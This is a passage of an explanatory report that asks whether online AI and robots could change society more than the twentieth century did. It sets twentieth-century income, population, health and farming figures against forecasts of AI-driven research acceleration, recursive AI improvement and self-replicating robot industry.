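# Could AI and robots change society more than the twentieth century did, and what collapse would prevent it?

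## The question, and how much the twentieth century changed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming, planning or recognising objects. Online AI acts only through computers and networks. It includes chatbots, agents that write code or do research, and personal agents that run errands over the internet. AI robots, such as humanoids, factory arms and driverless vehicles, are machines that do physical work under AI control.

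One claim is that online AI and AI robots together could change society more than everything that happened between 1900 and 2000, and that they will do so unless society collapses. The second part is much stronger than the first. It is false if anything milder than a collapse can keep the change smaller than the twentieth century's, such as slow adoption, a lasting ban, or a persistent set of jobs that machines do badly.

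Some researchers and economists expect a change larger than the twentieth century's, and expect it soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Others expect a change that is still large, but slower and smaller, because new technology takes time to spread. A third group expects societal collapse to cut the change short. Collapse here means a deep, wide and lasting loss of population, government, or social and economic complexity.

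Diffusion is the spread of a technology from invention to general use, including the reorganisation of work around it. It can take centuries, as Jason Crawford's essay for Roots of Progress shows with the threshing machine, which breaks wheat kernels out of their shells. The idea appears in English royal documents from 1636. Inventors in the 1700s built models that bruised the grain or fell apart, and farmers did not widely adopt the machine until the mid-1800s, when machine shops could make precise parts and railways could deliver the product.

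Whichever view is right, the comparison needs a figure for what happened between 1900 and 2000.

### Output, population and income

Economists usually start from GDP per person, which is a country's yearly output of finished goods and services, corrected for inflation and divided by its population. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* also treats it as a broad measure of average income. The economist Angus Maddison produced the best-known long-run estimates, which Bolt and van Zanden, economic historians at Groningen and Utrecht, have revised. These are their revised figures in 2011 US dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

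| GDP per person | 1900 | 1950 | 2000 | Multiple, 1900–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2,212 | 3,351 | 9,915 | 4.5 |
| United States | 8,038 | 15,240 | 45,886 | 5.7 |
| Britain | 7,594 | 11,061 | 31,946 | 4.2 |
| Western Europe | 4,724 | 7,263 | 32,536 | 6.9 |
| Japan | 2,123 | 3,062 | 33,211 | 15.6 |
| Argentina | 4,583 | 7,949 | 14,369 | 3.1 |
| India | 955 | 987 | 2,753 | 2.9 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 850 | 1,323 | 1,981 | 2.3 |

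Most of the twentieth century's rise in the world's average income came after 1950. Income grew by about 50% in the first half of the century, with its two world wars and a depression, then tripled in the second half.

Total output grew far more than income per person because the population grew too. The United Nations paper *How much do we know about urban growth in the late 20th century?* gives a world population of about 1.7 billion in 1900, and the United Nations' *World Urbanization Prospects* (2006) gives 6.09 billion in 2000. Multiplying population by income per person gives a world output of roughly $3.8 trillion in 1900 and $60 trillion in 2000, a sixteenfold rise. The data site HumanProgress gives a slightly lower starting figure of $3.4 trillion and growth of slightly more than 3% a year since then, which comes to about nineteenfold over a century. Without population growth, the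 rise in income per person would have made the world economy only 4.5 times as large.

The figures for 1900 are partly guesswork, because few governments then collected the statistics needed to calculate GDP. Bolt and van Zanden call the pre-1950 estimates for sub-Saharan Africa, except South Africa, highly speculative. The rise in world output can't be estimated much more precisely than "between fifteen and twenty times".

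### Health, cities, farms, energy and weapons

World life expectancy rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*. This is how long a newborn would live on average if the risk of dying at each age stayed as it was in that year. Part of the gain came from fewer childhood deaths, but life expectancy also rose at older ages. In the United States, which was already rich for the time, life expectancy rose from 47 in 1900 to 78.7 by the time of HumanProgress's comparison.

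Child mortality fell much faster after 1950 than before. Our World in Data estimates that the global rate was about 43% in 1800, 22.5% in 1950 and 4.5% in 2015. It roughly halved over the first 150 years, then fell by a factor of five in the next 65.

In 1900, 220 million people lived in cities, or 13% of humanity. By 2000, 2.84 billion did, or 46.7%, according to the United Nations. Another 3.24 billion people still lived in the countryside in 2000, nearly twice the entire world population of 1900. About two thirds of city dwellers in 1900 lived in the regions that the United Nations classes as more developed (Europe, North America, Japan, Australia and New Zealand), but by 1968 the poorer regions had more city dwellers. Two cities had at least ten million inhabitants in 1950, and twenty did by 2005.

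Work changed most visibly on farms. American farms employed 38% of the country's labour force in 1900, 11% in 1950 and 3% in 1992, according to the National Academies' *Colleges of Agriculture at the Land Grant Universities* (1995). As the number of farms fell, the average farm grew from 146 acres to 441 over the century and went from about five products to little more than one, according to Effland and Dimitri's *Milestones in U.S. Farming and Farm Policy* (2005). Farmers also kept 22 million work animals early in the century, according to the USDA's *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*, but by 1970 tractors and other machines had replaced them. Farming is perhaps the clearest case of machines taking over most of a major occupation, and the change took most of a lifetime.

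Energy use rose more slowly than income. Between 1900 and 1997, Americans nearly tripled the energy they used per person, while the output they got from each barrel of oil or ton of coal more than doubled, according to PBS's *Energy Consumption*. Nearly all of the increase per person came before 1973. Over the following decades, output per person grew by 51% with no extra energy. PBS also measured energy use in a unit devised by the designer Buckminster Fuller, equal to the physical labour of one hard-working man for a year. By the end of the century, the average American used more than 8,000 of these units.

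Schooling also spread, including in many countries whose incomes fell further behind. The Human Development Index combines schooling, income and life expectancy. The economic historian Crafts (2000) reported that the index improved widely over the century, while the income gap between the rich economies and many developing ones widened to an unprecedented degree.

Destructive power has no comparable index. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of what appeared between 1925 and 2025 includes jet aircraft, unmanned drones and the atomic bomb, alongside penicillin, oral contraceptives, digital computers and synthetic fertiliser. In August 1945 the United States twice destroyed a city with a single bomb, which no government could have done in 1900. That change can't be expressed as a multiple because the starting figure was zero.

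### The world and the frontier economy

Much of this change consisted of people getting what others already had. A poor country can grow quickly by adopting machines, medicines and methods developed in richer countries, which economists call catch-up growth. Japan is a leading example. Harper College's *Urbanization* reports that just over 10% of Japanese lived in cities in 1900, compared with 40% of Americans, and that a century later the share was close to 80% in both countries. Japanese income rose from about a quarter of the American level to nearly three quarters.

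The world as a whole did not catch up with the United States in income, though. American GDP per person was 3.6 times the world average in 1900 and 4.6 times in 2000. Japan and Western Europe narrowed the gap while India, Argentina and most of Africa fell further behind, and population grew fastest in the poorer regions, which pulled the average down. Catching up was much more widespread in health, where a country could halve its child deaths without first becoming rich.

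A frontier economy already uses the best available technology, so it can grow only as fast as new technology and new ways of working arrive. The United States is the usual example. In *Macrohistory in Six Facts* (2026), the economist Basil Halperin described growth there as "shockingly steady", at about 2% a year in GDP per person for the last 150 years, with a temporary dip for the Great Depression. Running water, electricity, cars, computers and the web all arrived during that time, but none of them shows up as a bend in the line on a chart of American income.

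How steady American growth looks depends somewhat on the source. In Bolt and van Zanden's table, American income grew by about 1.3% a year from 1900 to 1950 and 2.2% from 1950 to 2000, a 5.7-fold rise over the century. PBS put the rise at more than sevenfold by 1997. Part of the gap probably comes from a correction Bolt and van Zanden made. A direct comparison for 1907 to 1909 had put American income 26% above British income, and they altered the American series for 1908 to 1950 to fit it, which made the Americans of 1900 richer and their later growth slower. In a later update they altered the British series instead. A sevenfold rise, which steady growth of 2% a year would produce, is a round figure towards the upper end of the estimates. The rest of this report uses it as the main economic yardstick.

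The straight line may mean that even the greatest inventions barely affect growth, in which case AI will barely affect it either. But it is at least as likely that growth would have faded without them, and that each new invention kept growth going as the gains from an older one ran out. AI could then be as important as electricity and still leave growth at 2%.

### The growth arithmetic

Income that grows at a rate *g* for *n* years ends up (1 + *g*)^*n* times as large. At 2% for 100 years, that is 1.02^100, or about 7.2. The growth rate that would produce the same rise in a shorter time is the *n*th root of 7.2, minus 1, where *n* is now the shorter number of years. The table gives these rates for the sevenfold rise and for the two world figures.

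| Time taken | Sevenfold rise in US GDP per person | 4.5-fold rise in world GDP per person | Sixteenfold rise in world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 2.0% a year | 1.5% a year | 2.8% a year |
| 50 years | 4.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| 25 years | 8.2% | 6.2% | 11.7% |
| 10 years | 21.9% | 16.2% | 32.0% |

The upper rows have partial precedents. Western Europe's income per person grew by about 4% a year between 1950 and 1970. Japan's grew by 6.7% a year between 1950 and 1980, rising sevenfold from $3,062 to $21,404. Both were rebuilding after a war and adopting more advanced American technology. The United States has never sustained anything close to Japan's pace for a generation. Even Japan's fastest decade, the 1960s, averaged only a little over 9% a year, less than half the rate needed to fit a century's growth into a decade, as in the bottom row. Economists call growth of 20 to 30% a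 year or more "explosive growth", which is about ten times today's rate.

Part of the twentieth-century growth in the last column came from a population boom. If population stayed level, output per person would have to rise sixteenfold to match it. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, population growth could support an economy that doubles much faster than every 10 to 20 years only if birth rates changed radically or machines could take the place of human workers. Ordinary forecasts fall far short of a sixteenfold rise. HumanProgress quotes a middle-of-the-road scenario from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, in which world output grows about fivefold, from $121 trillion in 2018 to about $600 trillion in 2100.

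### Three tests of "exceed"

A change can exceed the twentieth century's by being larger in total, happening faster, or altering how people live more deeply. People who argue about AI often switch between these meanings without saying so.

The total size of the change should be measured as a multiple of starting income, with a deadline, because a test in dollars is far too easy to pass. The average American of 2000 had about $37,800 a year more than the average American of 1900. At 2% growth from the 2016 level, average income rises by that much again in 27 years, with no help from AI beyond whatever is needed to maintain that growth. A full century at 2% would only match the twentieth century's multiple. For AI to bring a larger change by this measure, income in the frontier economy has to rise more than sevenfold within a century, which means growth averaging more than 2% a year.

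The question of speed is whether the same change would happen in less time. A faster history would also be a different one, since people do not think faster when technology advances faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagined the events after 1925 running at ten times their real pace. The Second World War would be over in about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been different and riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse also described the same idea in reverse, with technology advancing on its real schedule but everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

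The depth of a change is how much it affects what people do all day, where they live, how many of their children survive, and who holds power over them. The fall of American farm work from 38% of the labour force to 3% was a deep change, and so was the end of the European colonial empires. There is no natural way to convert either into an amount of income. An economy could grow tenfold because companies build data centres and robots for one another, while households live much as before. That change would be large and fast but not deep. Oral contraceptives, by contrast, altered the lives of a great many women, but their arrival isn't visible on a chart of GDP.

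### What GDP leaves out

GDP per person tracks much of what people care about. Halperin plotted it against other measures and found that people in richer countries live longer, lose fewer babies, work fewer hours, trust their neighbours more and report more satisfaction with their lives. They also emit more carbon dioxide. These are correlations, as Halperin noted, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the income itself.

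New goods are the largest gap in a comparison across a century. Statisticians correct for inflation by comparing what the same things cost at two dates, which works poorly for things that did not exist at the earlier date. No sum of money would have bought penicillin in 1900. An American with an income of $8,038 in 2011 dollars could not buy most of what a modern shop sells, because those goods did not exist yet. Adjustments for the growing variety of goods exist, but AI Impacts, for example, used a version of the economist Bradford DeLong's world output figures without them.

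What households buy changes greatly over long periods, and so do relative prices. Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, illustrated this with British household spending in 1688 and 1996, and acknowledged that the effect on comparisons between countries needed investigation. The choice of price year can also produce absurd results. When Bolt and van Zanden projected incomes backwards using relative prices from 2011, a year when oil was very expensive, Iraq came out as the richest country in the world in 1820. They returned to 1990 prices for the historical part of the series.

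Much of the third test, the depth of change in how people live, has no market price. When medicine saves a child's life, that year's GDP includes the cost of the medicine but not the value of the child's survival. GDP also omits most damage to nature, although McNeill (2000), in *Something New Under the Sun*, considered the twentieth century the most intense period of environmental change in world history, and thought humans had caused the overwhelming share of it. Smil (2017), in *Energy and Civilization*, credited modern energy use with real affluence and a better quality of life for most people, but warned that some of its consequences might endanger the foundations of modern civilisation if they continue. GDP counts government spending on nuclear warheads as output without subtracting anything for the risk of nuclear war.

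GDP probably understates how much changed between 1900 and 2000, so AI would have to change society more than GDP figures suggest to surpass the twentieth century. GDP could also miss part of AI's effect, because much of what online AI supplies, such as advice, translation and tutoring, is free or nearly free. An economy could then change a great deal while its growth rate stayed near 2%, and we would need other evidence to judge how deep the change was.

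### "Larger than the Industrial Revolution"

People who expect much from AI more often compare it with the Industrial Revolution than with the twentieth century. The two comparisons are easy to confuse, but they measure different things.

The Industrial Revolution matters to economists because growth itself sped up. In Halperin's rough figures, growth in income per person rose from 0.01% a year to 0.1% around 1750, to 1% around 1870, and then to the modern 2%. Crawford regards the whole episode as one phase of a much longer acceleration. But British income per person rose only 2.3-fold between 1820 and 1900, compared with 4.2-fold over the next century. The twentieth century is therefore harder to beat on total income growth, while the Industrial Revolution is harder to beat on the change in the growth rate, which hardly shifted in the most advanced economies during the twentieth century.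 Another century of 2% growth would match the last one's rise in income without an acceleration like the Industrial Revolution's.

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate, in two versions. If AI turns out like earlier information technology, growth in income per person settles at about 2.1% a year from the middle of this century. Without AI, it falls to 1.8% by 2100. If AI turns out like an industrial revolution, growth reaches 4.1% in 2100. At a constant 2.1%, income takes 95 years to rise sevenfold, so an AI no more important than computers would raise incomes roughly as much as the twentieth century did, in about the same time. At a constant 4.1%, the same rise takes 49 years. Even 4.1% would be a small increase in the growth rate compared with the jumps in Halperin's list, two of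 which were tenfold. Another tenfold jump would mean growth of 20% a year and a sevenfold rise in income in eleven years. "As big as the Industrial Revolution" can therefore mean anything from a doubling of growth to explosive growth, depending on the forecaster.

For most of humanity, the Industrial Revolution and the twentieth century also overlap. Crawford describes the Industrial Revolution as the shift from an economy of farming and crafts to one of energy and machines. In 1900 that shift had barely begun outside Europe, North America and a few other places, and seven people in eight lived in the countryside. India's income per person was hardly higher in 1950 than in 1900. Much of the change in the twentieth century came from the Industrial Revolution spreading to people it had not yet reached, and in the poorest countries the shift was still incomplete when the century ended.

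## The case that AI will bring a century of change in a decade

New technology comes from researchers, and their number grows slowly, but AI may soon be able to do their work. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would increase the world's research effort so quickly that technology would advance at least ten times faster than it does now. They consider this more likely than not, unless there is an agreement to slow AI down. The decade they describe would begin soon after AI matches human researchers, whenever that happens.

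### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine history after 1925 running ten times as fast, including wars and crises as well as inventions. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. After the European empires dissolve, thirty newly independent states form within a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse then ask the reader to imagine the same speedup in the future, so that whatever people would have invented by 2125 at the usual pace arrives within a decade.

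In these calculations, "a century" means only a hundred years of growth at 1.25% a year in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more workers and more capital do not explain. That multiplies productivity by about 3.5. Income rises further than productivity over a century because people also build more machines, buildings and power stations. A century's worth of productivity growth would probably not bring the full sevenfold rise in income until people had built this extra capital.

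### Whether AI can do the research

The ten years can't begin until AI can do almost all the mental work of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought this likely within two decades and quite possible within one. Their evidence, from early 2025, was mostly the speed of improvement. On a test of PhD-level science questions, the AI model GPT-4 did little better than guessing, and 18 months later the best models beat human experts. The length of AI research tasks that the best models could generally complete was doubling about every seven months. But they pointed out that these tests consist of well-defined tasks with quick feedback, whereas real researchers have to choose their questions and often wait days for an experiment to finish.

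Some AI company leaders expect the necessary ability much sooner. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that if the trend of the past decade continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Specialised AI has already made the study of protein structures much faster. Scientists have used AlphaFold, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that matching what AlphaFold did in one year would have taken 80 years and 300 billion hours of research with laboratory methods.

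They also note that AlphaFold mainly predicts a protein's final shape, without explaining why it folds that way, and that laboratory methods still reveal details that affect whether a drug works.

AlphaFold is strong evidence that AI can do one laborious part of research far faster than people can. It is weaker evidence that AI can do most research, because its designers built it to solve one kind of problem.

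### How fast research effort could grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers it would take to contribute as much. Its growth depends on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and inference compute. Training compute is the computation companies use to build a model, and algorithmic efficiency is how much ability they get from a given amount of it. Inference compute is the computation available to run finished models, which limits how many copies can work at once.

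| | Growth a year, 2025 trend | Growth a year, conservative scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5-fold | none |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Inference compute | 2.5-fold | 2-fold |
| AI research effort | 25-fold | 5-fold |
| Human research effort | 4% | 4% |

Growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency together improve training more than tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that developers could turn all of this into lower running costs, which had already been falling about tenfold a year. Text that cost $20 to generate with a leading model in late 2022 cost about $0.04 with a better model within three years. If, after a year, each copy of an AI model costs a tenth as much to run and there is 2.5 times as much computation to run copies on, 25 times as many copies can work. At that pace, AI research effort doubles about every two and a half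 months, while human research effort takes about 18 years to double.

They also wrote that total research effort would grow far faster than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. This is true if we divide the yearly percentage by 100. A 25-fold rise is growth of 2,400% a year, and a hundredth of that is 24%, still six times the human rate. But 24% a year multiplies research effort by less than nine over a decade, and their model requires a factor of about 600 for a century of change in that time. If each doubling instead takes 100 times as long, AI research effort grows by only about 3% a year, more slowly than human effort does now.

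The conservative scenario supports their conclusion better. In it, training runs stop growing because there isn't enough electricity, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, so after a decade it is about ten million times as large.

### From research effort to technology

More research does not produce proportionally more technology. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work, and people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a standard formula from growth economics:

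growth rate of technology = *α* × *S*^0.75 × *A*^−2.4

*S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology, and *α* is a constant. Doubling research effort raises the pace by only 68%, because some of the work is duplicated. Doubling the level of technology cuts the pace to about a fifth unless effort rises too, because ideas get harder to find. The numbers come from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that research effort rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate.

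With research effort growing by 4% a year, the formula gives the usual 1.25% growth in productivity. Making technology advance ten times faster first takes a 21.5-fold jump in effort, since 21.5^0.75 is about 10. Ideas then also run out ten times faster, so effort has to keep growing by 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. Together, the two increases multiply effort by about 620. If effort rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it has to double roughly every year.

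The conservative scenario's ten-million-fold increase in research effort is far more than enough for a century of progress. In the formula, it raises productivity about 50-fold, equal to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. But economists fitted the formula to a period in which research effort grew by a few percent a year, and nobody has observed the effect of a ten-million-fold increase.

### When experiments are the limit

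Research also takes laboratories, equipment and time. Better design cannot shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some experiments have to run one after another, and that others need pilot plants, lab equipment or people to do physical work. If AI makes thinking abundant while the supply of facilities, equipment and workers grows slowly, each extra AI researcher adds less than the one before.

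Official schedules can add delay after an experiment has finished. In 2020, advisers to the FDA, the American drug regulator, met to consider emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the companies announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring the FDA to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. More researchers, human or AI, would not have shortened that wait.

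To account for physical limits, MacAskill and Moorhouse gave thinking a 70% weight in research, based on the share of research budgets spent on staff, and held everything physical constant. By their formula, this raises the required increase in mental effort from about 600-fold to a little over 7,000-fold. They allowed for 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of the increase in the conservative scenario.

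MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons for thinking this allowance is large enough. AI systems could put the equivalent of millions of years of human thought into choosing and designing experiments, and could get more out of old data. Simulations could replace some physical tests, and robots could eventually run many others. They expect progress to be fastest in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and think a century's worth of progress could arrive even if medicine and particle physics made none.

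That last reason is weaker than it looks. They acknowledge that a field that advances quickly can shrink as a share of the economy, so average progress across fields can overstate the effect on output. A decade of brilliant mathematics but no new medicines would also change how people live much less than the twentieth century did.

The allowance depends on the assumption that enough thinking can always make up for missing laboratories. A footnote in the paper, based on a point by the economist Philip Trammell, gives an alternative in which AI researchers first do the work they can divide among themselves, then increasingly wait for experiments that must run one after another. Under this alternative, a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises productivity growth to about 20% a year, a little more than ten times the usual rate, before accounting for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.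 MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that the case "no longer seems clear" once that difficulty is included. The assumption is probably the most doubtful step in their argument, because we can't infer from the trend in computing power how far thinking can replace experiments.

### AI that improves AI

Much of the work at AI companies is research, so better AI can help build still better AI. This feedback loop could make progress speed up by itself, or it could fade. The Xerox 914 of 1959, the first successful office photocopier, made researchers slightly more productive, including those at Xerox who designed the next photocopier, but that loop faded almost at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of AI research speeding up in this way at roughly even, though their case for a century of change in a decade does not require it.

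Whether AI progress speeds up depends on the rate of return to research, which is the number of times AI's performance doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that the first doubling of total research takes 12 months. Each further doubling takes twice as much work as the one before. With a return of 1.5, the AI workforce becomes 2.8 times as productive with each doubling, so the next one takes about 71% as long, or 8.5 months for the second. With a return of 0.5, the workforce becomes only 1.4 times as productive, so the second doubling takes about 17 months and later ones take even longer.

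| Rate of return | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 | 48 |

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a rough estimate of the return on AI research effort in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Situational Awareness. Algorithms had been improving about a hundredfold every four years, while research effort at a leading laboratory had grown perhaps tenfold. That is a return of 2, because a tenfold increase in effort brought the equivalent of two successive tenfold improvements. Aschenbrenner added that even with a return below 1, a million-fold increase in research effort would bring a very large one-time gain before progress slowed.

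Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used more recent figures, in which staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, or 31-fold over four years. Putting that growth into Aschenbrenner's calculation lowers the return from 2 to about 1.3.

Tadepalli also split the return into two parts, efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power supplies on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to both exceed one. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks quickly, but the tasks left to people still hold up progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

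The efficiency return was 1.07, which is barely enough. In the example above, each doubling would take only about 5% less time than the last. The capability return was 3.45, which is more than enough. Tadepalli based it on data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI. METR measures the length of the longest tasks that models complete half the time, based on how long skilled people need to do them. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work still left to people, and attributed a little under half of the trend to better software.

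These estimates are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew each input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded one in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how widely the published evidence varies. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the draws.

Estimates of how fast AI algorithms become more efficient range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. The lowest comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations and found that most past gains depended on training ever larger models. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario assumes that algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year after training runs stop growing, so it is less conservative than it looks if future gains also depend on larger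 models. If algorithms improved by only 9% a year, research effort would rise about 2,400-fold in a decade. That is enough for their basic model, but less than the 10,000-fold increase they use to allow for physical limits.

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and a shortage of it could stop the loop even if both returns are high. The model also leaves out fully automated research and AI that chooses research topics better than the best people do, either of which could make progress faster than the model predicts.

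Amodei became more confident about the loop between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 he expected it to have a smaller effect than people might imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, according to a LessWrong discussion of his essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*. By January 2026 he thought AI might be one or two years from building its successor by itself, in a passage quoted in Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*.

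### Forecasts of economic growth

Faster research does not translate directly into a growth rate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse gave no forecast for GDP. Amodei has said AI could push growth to 10 to 15% a year, according to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, and his January 2026 essay raised the upper figure to 20%, according to Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*. If population stayed level, income would rise sevenfold in about 21 years at 10% and 11 years at 20%, so only the top of Amodei's range comes close to a century of growth in a decade.

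In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner forecast growth of 30% a year or more. At 30%, the sevenfold rise would take seven and a half years. His forecast assumes that AI solves the remaining problems in robotics and that machines can then do all human work. He expected some delay from regulation, such as laws requiring doctors and lawyers to be human, and from people who prefer a human nanny. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s, which OODA Loop reads as growth of 100% a year. At that rate, the sevenfold rise would take under three years.

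These figures are forecasts, and Amodei and Douglas work for a company that sells AI. Besides fast research, the forecasts require companies to build the new technology and people to buy it. Growth models in which some work stays slow give much lower figures.

According to Lockwood, in *From Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He was very sceptical, however, that a century of progress could fit into one year.

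### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 a much wider group of economists supported the possibility of such a change. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised a short statement on AI and the economy. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it by its release on 13 July, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later the number of signatories was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

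The statement's signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful" within a decade. They say this could drive an economic change "larger than the Industrial Revolution" in far less time, and could bring large-scale job losses as well as major gains in living standards. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these effects and build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

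Because the statement uses "may" and "could", an economist who thinks there is a one in twenty chance of such a transformation can sign it as honestly as one who expects it. The statement gives no growth rate, and "larger than the Industrial Revolution" has no single meaning in economics. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, described it as a demand for better information rather than a set of predictions. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, a prominent sceptic of claims that AI will greatly raise productivity, also signed it. The signatures show that many leading economists think the possibility is worth preparing for, but not how likely they think it is.

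The economist John Cochrane objected to the call for action. He argued that policymakers would be steering a technology before they had any idea what they were doing, and he was glad that nobody had done the same with the steam engine. He did not dispute the forecast and agreed that AI "might have big effects".

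## What robots would add

Faster research changes daily life only when somebody builds what researchers design. Online AI can plan a hospital, but people still have to dig the foundations, pour the concrete and lift the patients. Manufacturing, mining and construction employ about a quarter of the world's workers and produce about a quarter of its output, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. Farming, transport, cleaning and nursing are largely physical work too.

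Suppose online AI did every job outside industry at no cost, and everyone it replaced went to work in industry. Industry would have four times as many workers, so total output could rise about fourfold before workers ran out. If people still had to do half of all work, output could only double. By this arithmetic, a sevenfold rise requires machines to take over about six sevenths of all work. Industry is more than the remaining seventh, so machines would have to do some industrial work too.

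These figures aren't strict limits, because online AI could also design better tools and methods for manual workers. But engineers did that throughout the twentieth century, and American income still grew by only about 2% a year. Robots matter to the claim because they could remove the limits.

### Industry that builds its own workers

Extra machines are of little use today without people to run them. If robots could do those people's jobs, factories could produce their own workforce as well as their own equipment. Doubling the number of factories and robots would then double output, including the output of new factories and robots, and any gain in efficiency would make the next doubling faster. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought made this argument in 2025 and called the process an "industrial explosion". MacAskill and Moorhouse made a similar argument. The factories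 could also make more computer chips, so a chip shortage would not limit this loop as it would the one in which AI improves AI. Growth would slow only when natural resources became scarce.

Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, divide the process into three phases. In the first, AI directs human labour by designing machines and managing the people who build them. In the second, robot factories take over, and growth sustains itself once they can make more robots and factories without human help. The third is atomically precise manufacturing, which assembles products atom by atom. Nobody has that technology, but the case for a change larger than the twentieth century's doesn't depend on it.

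MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual start, since people would have to help build the first capable robots.

### How fast industry could double

The growth rate depends on how long an automated factory takes to copy itself and how much of its output goes into copying. Companies now need one to three years to build a power station or a high-tech factory, not counting permits, though Tesla finished its Shanghai car factory in ten months. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine factories that can each build a copy in two years, with three quarters of them doing so. The number of factories would grow 1.75-fold every two years, doubling about every two and a half years.

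Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reached a shorter time from much more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. Binder used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry holds. Binder replaced the workers with robots and chips, then used a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow while making all its own inputs.

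Physical output doubled roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed the result, because they are a small part of total output. Output grew this fast mainly because of reinvestment. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An economy that could double in a year by reinvesting everything would grow by 50% a year if it reinvested half, doubling about every 20 months.

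| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Factories that take two years to copy themselves, three quarters of them making copies (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 2.5 years |
| 2017 American production methods, everything reinvested (Binder) | about 1 year |
| The same, with half of output going to people (Binder) | 20 months |
| 2017 methods without fossil fuels (Binder) | closer to 2 years than 1 |
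| Robots that pay for themselves, all income spent on more robots (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | under 6 months |
| Comparison with fruit flies (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | under a week |

The six-month figure is based on how quickly a robot could pay for itself. A robot that works almost round the clock puts in about five times the hours of a full-time employee. If the employee earns $50,000 a year, the robot does $250,000 worth of work, less perhaps $25,000 in running costs, so a $100,000 robot pays for itself in under six months. But its owner can spend the profit on new robots only as fast as factories can make them, and the profit shrinks once robots are common enough to push down wages.

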